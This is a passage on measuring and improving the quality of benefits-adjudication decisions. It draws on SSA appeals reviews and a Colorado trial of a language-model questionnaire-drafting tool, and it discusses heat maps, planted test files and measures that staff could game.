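The SSA had at least as much reason to worry about consistency. In one SSA hearing office, one judge granted 89 percent of disability claims and another, serving the same population, granted 19 percent, according to research cited in a 2021 report by Ho and colleagues.

*Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Social Security Administration's appeals office standardized its case reviews. Its analysts used to write free-form notes about each case, which were hard to compare. The office defined a good decision as one that is factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record and in line with policy. It then gave analysts an electronic form that led them through the rules step by step to one of about 2,000 possible decision types, and stored their answers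 as data.

With these data, the office could draw heat maps, which are tables that use darker shading for more frequent errors. The housing allowance agency could make a simple one from three months of quality review. The review data would cover 1,200 files, 400 from each of three offices, and include 144 errors.

| Cause of the error | North office | Central office | South office |
|---|---|---|---|
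| Wages matched to the wrong person | 18 | 17 | 20 |
| Childminder's fees ignored | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Self-employed income miscalculated | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| Other | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 44 | 43 | 57 |

The rows suggest that staff in the South office need training on self-employed income, though a manager who looked only at the totals might conclude that they are careless. The first two problems occur about equally in all three offices, so their cause is probably the software or the rules. A fault log might reveal the same causes sooner, but only if somebody had noticed them.

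The SSA's appeals office also carried out "focused reviews" of how particular judges handled the evidence and the rules. It found that nearly all errors were inadvertent. Judges had developed shortcuts that usually, but not always, led to the right result. A caseworker would be taking a similar shortcut if she assumed that families without a nursery invoice have no childcare costs. She would be right about most of them but would miss those who pay a childminder, and telling her that her error rate is 12 percent would not help her find the mistake.

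Where the rules were unclear, staff proposed revisions, and the office made hundreds of changes to the manual for hearings and appeals. Judges could also see how often the appeals body agreed with their decisions and compare that rate with the averages for their office, their region and the country. Later, the SSA built software that checks draft decisions for about 30 kinds of quality problem.

This approach uses errors more sensibly than the Board did, but the evidence that it worked is weaker than the evidence that the Board's review didn't. No experiment compared SSA judges who received this feedback with judges who did not. Gerald Ray, who co-wrote the account, used to help run the appeals office. Cases completed per staff member there rose from 94 in fiscal year 2009 to 161 in 2017, but the office had also introduced productivity standards, and faster work isn't necessarily more accurate.

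### A trial in Colorado

Even an accurate quality review cannot by itself show why decisions improved. If the housing allowance agency buys new software and its error rate falls from 12 to 9 percent, the cause may be the software, a quieter month or a better manual. A trial in Colorado shows how misleading a comparison with past records can be.

For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with the state agency that decides unemployment insurance claims. When a worker has quit a job, a caseworker often has to send the worker or the employer further questions to find out why. The researchers built a language model tool that suggests topics and drafts the questions, which the caseworker can edit.

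Eight caseworkers handled 200 old claims that none of them had seen. Each claim went to four caseworkers, two with the tool and two without it, and every caseworker switched between the two conditions each week. Six members of the agency's quality assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them. They chose the one they thought would be better to send, so the comparison did not need a fixed definition of a good questionnaire.

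| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Tool's drafts without editing, against the questionnaires originally sent | Reviewers preferred the tool's draft in 54 percent of pairs and the original in 31 percent |
| Trial caseworkers without the tool, against the questionnaires originally sent | Reviewers preferred the trial version in 56 percent of pairs and the original in 26 percent |
| Trial caseworkers with the tool, against trial caseworkers without it | No significant difference in quality, and 4 seconds less drafting time on average |

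An agency that had made only the first comparison might have bought the tool. That result favored the tool, though it rested on only 90 pairs and was not statistically significant at the usual level. All eight caseworkers also called the tool useful. The second comparison shows that people working without any AI did about as well against the old questionnaires. The trial caseworkers may have been more skilled than their colleagues. They also had no backlog to clear and knew they were being studied.

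The tool may still help some people. Two caseworkers said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and reviewers strongly preferred the questionnaires these two wrote with it. Two people are too few to establish a benefit, but their results are a reason to run another trial with inexperienced staff.

Caseworkers sent the tool's draft unchanged only 22 percent of the time, and reviewers preferred the edited versions. The researchers saw this as a sign that staff were not relying on the tool too much. That seems fair for this trial, although staff with a full queue might edit less. The trial measured the quality of questions, so it is unknown whether better questions would have led to more accurate benefits decisions.

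### Planted test cases

An agency that gives the same old claim to several people can also use it as a planted test case. If the agency already knows the right answer, it can attach a wrong recommendation, put the file into a caseworker's queue and see whether she notices. The chatbot experiment with benefits advisers in Los Angeles worked similarly, but its participants knew they were in a study.

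Planting test files lets the agency decide how many errors there are to find. Without them, measuring its caseworkers' hit rate on 50 wrong denials would require drawing about 250 recommended denials at random, because one in five is wrong. If better software left only 60 wrong denials among 3,000, the agency would have to draw about 2,500. With planted files, it needs 50 containing wrong denials in either case, plus 50 with correct recommendations to measure the false-alarm rate. At 18 minutes each, these 100 files would take 30 hours a month, or 1 percent of the caseworkers' time.

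If caseworkers catch half of the 50 planted errors, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell whether the agency's review is close to useless or close to perfect. But each of the 25 caseworkers would get only two planted files, so the agency should use each file to start a conversation with the caseworker about it, not to score them.

Planted files carry several risks:

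- **Harm to real people.** The agency must never attach a false recommendation to a live application. It should use invented applicants, or closed files without names, and make sure that no test can trigger a payment or a letter.
- **Recognition.** An invented mother does not answer the telephone. Caseworkers who learn to spot such files will take special care over them, and the hit rate will look too high.
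- **The wrong faults.** Managers can plant only the errors they have thought of. Before anyone knew about the nursery rule, nobody would have planted a childminder case.
- **Changed behaviour.** If software errors are rare, planted ones can make up most of what a caseworker sees. She may become more alert, which helps applicants, but she may also start to override sound recommendations.
- **Distrust.** Staff who feel that managers are trying to trap them may stop reporting their own mistakes.
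- **Spoiled data.** The agency has to remove test files from its statistics and from the data it uses to train the next model.

The agency can reduce the distrust by announcing that it plants files, explaining why, and telling each caseworker afterwards which files were tests. It should also compare the share of errors caseworkers catch in planted files with the share they catch in its random sample. If they catch 80 percent of planted errors and 50 percent of real ones, the planted files are too easy or too obvious.

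### A set of measures

No single measure covers accuracy, speed and the use of overrides, and people can manipulate each of them. The agency could combine four.

| Measure | What it should judge | How people could game it | How to detect this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled accuracy, with wrong approvals and wrong denials reported separately and by group | The agency every month, and its offices every few months | Reviewers relax the standard, or managers leave out difficult files | An outside auditor draws the sample and decides a tenth of it again |
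| Override quality, meaning hit and false-alarm rates from the sample and from planted files | The software and the way the agency arranges its reviews | Caseworkers take special care over files that look like tests | Compare planted files with real ones |
| Timeliness, from a person's first application to the final result, including appeals and new applications | The agency and its offices | Staff persuade people to withdraw, or managers restart the clock | Count withdrawals, and follow people instead of files |
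| Appeals, with the reason for each reversal and whether it rested on new evidence | The rules, the software and the notices | Staff approve doubtful cases or discourage people from appealing | Check approvals, and denials that nobody appealed |

An agency should not use any of the four measures to set an individual caseworker's pay or rank. The samples are too small, and a caseworker has little control over the software, the length of the queue or an applicant's decision to appeal. A manager can judge her by checking a few files to see whether she opened the original documents, wrote down the fact that decided the case, asked for a missing receipt, and stopped making a mistake that a reviewer had explained to her. She could game this too, by writing notes about documents she did not read, but a reviewer with the same documents will sometimes find that a note is wrong.

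The yearly sample of 192 files can also inform this judgement. If a caseworker's error rate is 25 percent and her colleagues average 12, the difference is unlikely to be chance. A supervisor should check whether she gets harder cases than her colleagues, then review more of her files. Ignoring the result would be unfair to her applicants, but the sample alone is not fair grounds for dismissing her.

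The measures are most useful when their results conflict. Suppose caseworkers again avoid appeals by approving 500 doubtful applications a month, 300 of them from ineligible people. The appeals figure improves even though the agency's true error rate rises from 12 to 13 percent, and a monthly sample of 400 files is too small to show the rise. But the override count immediately rises by 500. If reviewers then re-decide a sample of 100 of those cases, which takes 30 hours, they will find about 60 mistakes, give or take 10.
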